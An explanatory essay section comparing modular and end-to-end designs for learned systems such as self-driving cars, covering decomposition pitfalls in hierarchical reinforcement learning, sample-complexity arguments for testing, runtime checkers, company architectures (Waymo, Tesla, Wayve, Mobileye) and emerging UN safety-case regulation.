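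In Dietterich's example, a robot in a two-room maze should reach a goal in as few moves as possible. Two doors lead from the left room to the right one, and the goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower. A component that learns to leave the left room as quickly as possible takes the nearer door. If the robot starts three moves from the lower door and five from the upper, it therefore reaches the goal in nine moves instead of seven.

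Decomposition can lower the probability of success in the same way. Suppose a component can reach the left door with probability 0.99 or the right door with probability 0.97, and the next component succeeds with probability 0.90 from the left door and 0.99 from the right. If either door counts as an exit, training favours the left one, and the system succeeds with probability 0.891 instead of the 0.960 it would achieve through the right door.

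Engineers can correct this by rewarding each exit according to its value for the rest of the task, in this case 0.90 and 0.99. But they don't know those values until they have trained the next component. Dietterich describes an algorithm by Dean and Lin that guesses the values, solves the subtasks, updates the guesses and repeats. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, though not always faster than solving the whole task at once.

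Another remedy is to train a separate component for each door and let the planner choose between them, but this requires more training and testing. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes a third remedy, giving the component relevant facts about the wider task, such as the final destination. The component can then pick the exit that suits the destination, but its guarantee must cover every destination.

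### A second attempt

In Neary and colleagues' framework, the whole run stops when a component exceeds its time limit, even if the robot could still recover. Suppose that, from every entry state, each of five components reaches its exit in 97% of runs and hits lava in 0.5%. In the other 2.5%, it runs out of time but is still in one of its entry states. The theorem gives a bound of 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.859 for the system. With one more attempt, each component would succeed with probability

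0.97 + 0.025 × 0.97 ≈ 0.994

and the system with probability 0.972. To prove this higher figure, engineers would have to add "may try again" to the high-level model as a possible outcome and bound its probability too. A monolithic policy can learn to recover without anyone listing the ways to do so, and a test of complete runs counts every recovery as a success.

### Drawing the boundaries

Somebody also has to choose the entry and exit conditions. Neary and colleagues assume that these come from a task designer, existing engineering or features of the environment. Choosing them is easy in a labyrinth with rooms and doors, but Dietterich found it "easy to make mistakes" even in small problems. In the two-room maze, for instance, a designer might let the right-hand component finish either by reaching the goal or by leaving the room. From most squares a door is nearer than the goal, so the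 robot goes back to the left room, whose component sends it to the right again, and so on forever. Neary and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that a component's exit conditions either equal the target states or do not overlap with them.

If a requirement depends on the past, such as visiting a petrol station exactly once, engineers can add a record of earlier events to the state. Neary and colleagues point out that requirements in temporal logic generally become tasks of reaching certain states in an MDP enlarged this way. This works only if someone can write the requirement down.

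That is much harder for self-driving cars, whose engineers usually divide the system by function instead of by stage of the journey. One module detects objects, another predicts how they will move and another plans a path, and all run many times a second. Neary and colleagues' theorem about sequences doesn't cover such modules, although the rules for contracts between simultaneous parts can. The interface between the modules is a description of the scene, and engineers disagree about whether anyone can specify a good one. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Dmitri Dolgov, co-CEO of the robotaxi company Waymo, says that nobody can simply list the variables a good driver needs. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, calls the interface between perception, prediction and planning "ill-defined" in a post that qwagrox reproduces in *A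 Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*.

### What gets lost between modules

Suppose a detection module reports an object only if it assigns the object a probability of at least 50%. If it estimates a 30% chance that a child is standing behind a parked van, it doesn't report the child, and the planner treats the road as empty. A single network could slow down in response to the 30% chance. Engineers can pass the probability to the planner, but they may then find that the planner also needs other information, such as which way the child is facing or whether a ball has just rolled out.

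End-to-end training doesn't require this list. It calculates how each number inside the network affected the driving and adjusts them all together, so the network learns what information to pass on. According to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy argues that it also teaches judgements that are hard to program, such as whether to enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle.

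The case for modules is that engineers can give each one a requirement, test it, and identify which one caused an accident. If a car hits a pedestrian, its records show whether the detector missed the person or the planner ignored a correct detection. Elluswamy concedes part of this. Understanding AI quotes him as saying that Tesla's earlier modular approach was "so much easier to debug". Mobileye's *Driving AI* adds that a network has trouble telling correct actions from incorrect ones when the correct ones are rare in its data. Mobileye sells modular systems, so it has an interest in this argument.

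Neither approach always needs less data. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) studies models that apply the same learned step T times, as a language model does when it writes word by word. It proves that if the learner sees the correct result of every step, the number of examples it needs doesn't depend on T. If the learner sees only final answers, the number grows at most in proportion to T, and for some problems it does grow that fast. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) notes that learning from final answers can also take an impractical amount of computation, even when the single step is easy to learn.

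But *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a problem in which learning a single step takes many examples but learning the final answer takes none, because the unknown details no longer affect the result after two steps. Similarly, a car that brakes for every dog doesn't need a module to identify breeds.

### Three failures at once

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, claim a much larger advantage for modules. They work at Mobileye, and their argument concerns systems that must almost never fail. To show that a black box fails with probability at most ε, a tester needs on the order of 1/ε examples. Now suppose an accident happens only if T modules fail at the same time, such as separate detectors for camera, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser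 light). Suppose also that each module's failure is at most c times as likely when the previous ones have failed as it is in general. Then

P(all fail) ≤ cᵀ × P(module 1 fails) × … × P(module T fails)

In their example, three modules each fail about once in a million cases and c is 1.1, so the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. About four million examples without a failure in any module would establish the three individual rates at 95% confidence. Establishing the bound by testing the whole system as a black box would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ examples.

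The mathematics is correct, but it applies only when the system fails if all the modules fail together. In the labyrinth, a single component's failure ends the run, so the failure probabilities add up instead of multiplying.

The value of c is also an assumption, and checking it cancels the method's savings in examples. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one vehicle in a million. To show that the radar misses no more than 1.1 in a million of the vehicles that the camera misses, engineers need about 2.7 million vehicles that the camera missed. Finding them takes 2.7 trillion examples, as many as testing the pair as a black box. If the radar misses 1% of the vehicles that the camera misses, perhaps because heavy rain affects both, the pair fails once in 100 million cases instead of once in a trillion. Engineers can argue from physics that different sensors fail for different reasons, but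 four million examples can't confirm it.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua similarly assume that a detector is no more likely to miss a vehicle in a dangerous position than any other vehicle, since dangerous vehicles are close and rare types are more often at the roadside. This is usually plausible, but a lorry lying on its side across the lane is both dangerous and unusual.

The bound for the whole car includes the probability of an accident when every module works properly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a tyre that suddenly explodes and assume that such events are rare enough to ignore. But this probability also covers every mistake that nobody assigned to a module. Bounding this probability from data again takes on the order of 1/ε examples.

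The argument therefore supports redundancy more than modularity. Two end-to-end networks with different sensors would also provide redundancy, if engineers had a way to combine their decisions. Slides from Mobileye describe a way to do this with three systems. A primary system proposes an answer, such as where the lane is, a guardian judges whether the proposal is valid, and a fallback supplies the answer if it isn't. The combination fails only if at least two of the three systems fail. If each fails independently with probability ε, the combined failure probability is at most about 3ε², or three in a million for ε = 0.001. But if 1% of each system's failures affect all three at once, that adds another ten in a million.

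Simpler forms of redundancy can make the ride worse. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* reports that unnecessary braking triples if a car brakes whenever any of three sensors signals it to.

### Four self-driving systems

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system with three large learned parts. One quickly combines camera, lidar and radar data. Another, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. The third, a decoder, predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. The parts exchange learned representations and are trained together. The system also produces explicit lists of objects and road features, which engineers and other programs can check. A separate onboard layer checks each proposed path.

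Waymo rejects both the many small models of early self-driving cars and pure end-to-end systems. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the former "modular spaghetti" and warns that the latter risk "black box failures". In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai says that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar. Neither source gives figures for the systems Waymo tried. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its head start.

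Tesla takes the opposite position. According to Teslarati, Elluswamy describes one continuously trained network that maps sensor inputs to controls. Tesla tests new versions in a learned simulator and has built tools to interpret the network, for example by reconstructing the scene in three dimensions. The report contains no crash or failure rates.

Wayve, which supplies driving software to car manufacturers, also trains one large network. Wayve's CEO, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that the company can't just add data and hope that hallucinations disappear. He says the architecture has to be "functionally safe" and support a "behavioral safety case". He responds to the criticism that such networks are opaque by saying that engineers now have good tools for understanding them, and that it is naive to expect a complex intelligent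 machine to be strictly interpretable. University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes a framework that Wayve helped to develop for testing driving datasets. Good data may make a network safer, but it doesn't bound the network's failure probability.

Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes the most modular of the four systems. That system has separate models for sensing, planning and acting, several independent kinds of sensor, and safety rules that engineers write instead of leaving them to training.

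The companies may differ less than they suggest. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo points out in Understanding AI that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, which also works for a system with modules. Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", although Understanding AI could find no details of how it works.

Joint training weakens the case for testing modules separately. Waymo's engineers can check whether the sensor module lists every object in a scene, but the decoder also receives learned representations, which might cause errors even if the list is correct. If retraining changes all the parts at once, engineers can't reuse the old test results for any of them, so they lose the main benefit of separate components.

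### What the companies can prove

Waymo's published evidence is mainly statistical. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports 82% to 92% fewer crashes in three categories than human drivers, over more than 170 million miles. This is evidence about the complete system, and it would be equally valid if the car ran on a single network.

Mobileye argues that such figures are necessary but not sufficient. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires a car to fail no more often than human drivers and also to eliminate unreasonable risk. It adds the second requirement because human averages include drunk and careless drivers, so a car could match the average and still behave recklessly.

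Mobileye also has the closest thing to a proof, a set of mathematical rules known as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, introduced. A rule about following distance illustrates what rules of this kind can prove. Suppose two cars travel at 30 metres per second. The one in front can brake at up to 8 m/s², and the one behind reacts after half a second and then brakes at 4 m/s². The rear car stays clear if the gap is more than

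30 × 0.5 + 30²/(2 × 4) − 30²/(2 × 8) ≈ 71 metres

The proof applies whatever the rest of the software does, provided that the rear car detects the car in front, measures the gap and the speeds correctly, and brakes as assumed.

RSS is meant to ensure that a car doesn't cause accidents for which it can be blamed, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Intel and Mobileye Offer Formula to Prove Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*. This goal differs from a task requirement because a car could meet it by never driving. None of the four companies' accounts contains a proved lower bound on the probability that a car completes its trip, or completes it without a crash. No deployed self-driving system, whether modular or end-to-end, appears to have one.

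### A checker beside the driver

Builders often compromise by running a learned policy beside a separate checker, much like a shield. Waymo's onboard validation layer compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws. But Waymo describes the layer as "AI-based", with techniques that include reinforcement learning, so the layer may be hard to verify too.

A checker also helps less if it shares the policy's mistakes. Suppose a policy proposes a dangerous path on one trip in 1,000, half the time because it missed an object. A checker with its own sensors and software might catch 99% of these paths, leaving one dangerous trip in 100,000. A checker that relies on the policy's view of the scene might catch 99% of the other errors but none of those caused by a missed object, leaving about one dangerous trip in 2,000. Waymo calls its checking layer independent, but wrote in 2025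 that the decoder that proposes the paths also produces "signals for trajectory validation". Waymo hasn't explained how much the layer depends on these signals.

*Certified Control* argues that the classic runtime monitor is inadequate for self-driving cars, and proposes that the main system, which may be a neural network, submit evidence with each action, such as the laser measurements that show the lane is clear. A small program checks the evidence. Checking evidence is much simpler than finding it, so engineers have a better chance of verifying this program. The researchers tested the idea in simulation and on a small racing car. As with a shield, a proof about the checker would cover safety but not whether the car reaches its destination.

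In the Sequoia Capital interview, Kendall says that hybrids of hand-written rules and a learned system can "get the worst of both worlds" or just add cost and complexity. This can happen when a strict checker keeps rejecting good paths. But Kendall also wants an architecture that is safe by design, so his disagreement with Waymo is partly about whether the safeguards should be learned with the rest of the network or kept separate.

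### What regulators ask for

The new international rules for self-driving cars require a safety case, which is a structured set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Their evidence should come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Authorities review the safety case, and manufacturers must monitor the cars in service and report serious events.

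A proof or a statistical bound can be part of this evidence, but the rules don't prescribe a success probability such as 0.95. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the global text avoids a single performance threshold. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs says the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. Manufacturers can therefore choose either architecture. A modular system may make the safety argument easier to organise, because engineers can assign each claim to a part. An end-to-end developer can also offer evidence about how the whole car behaves.

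UN News (2026) reported in June that the UN's vehicle forum had adopted the framework as a UN Regulation and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, while each country can choose whether to adopt the Global Technical Regulation. The UN Regulation is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do.

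The European Union already has rules for fully automated vehicles, which combine performance requirements and tests with documentation showing that the system poses no unreasonable safety risk (EUR-Lex). The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. The country's road safety regulator is updating its voluntary guidance, and a document from October on GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the safety case as a possible chapter.

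The new UN rules apply only to systems that perform the whole driving task, even if only under certain conditions. They exclude driver assistance, in which a person must supervise the car. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in Wayve, says the first consumer cars with Wayve's software will go on sale in 2027 with "hands-off" driving at the assistance level. The rules will therefore not require a safety case for those cars, even though a single end-to-end network may be doing most of the driving.
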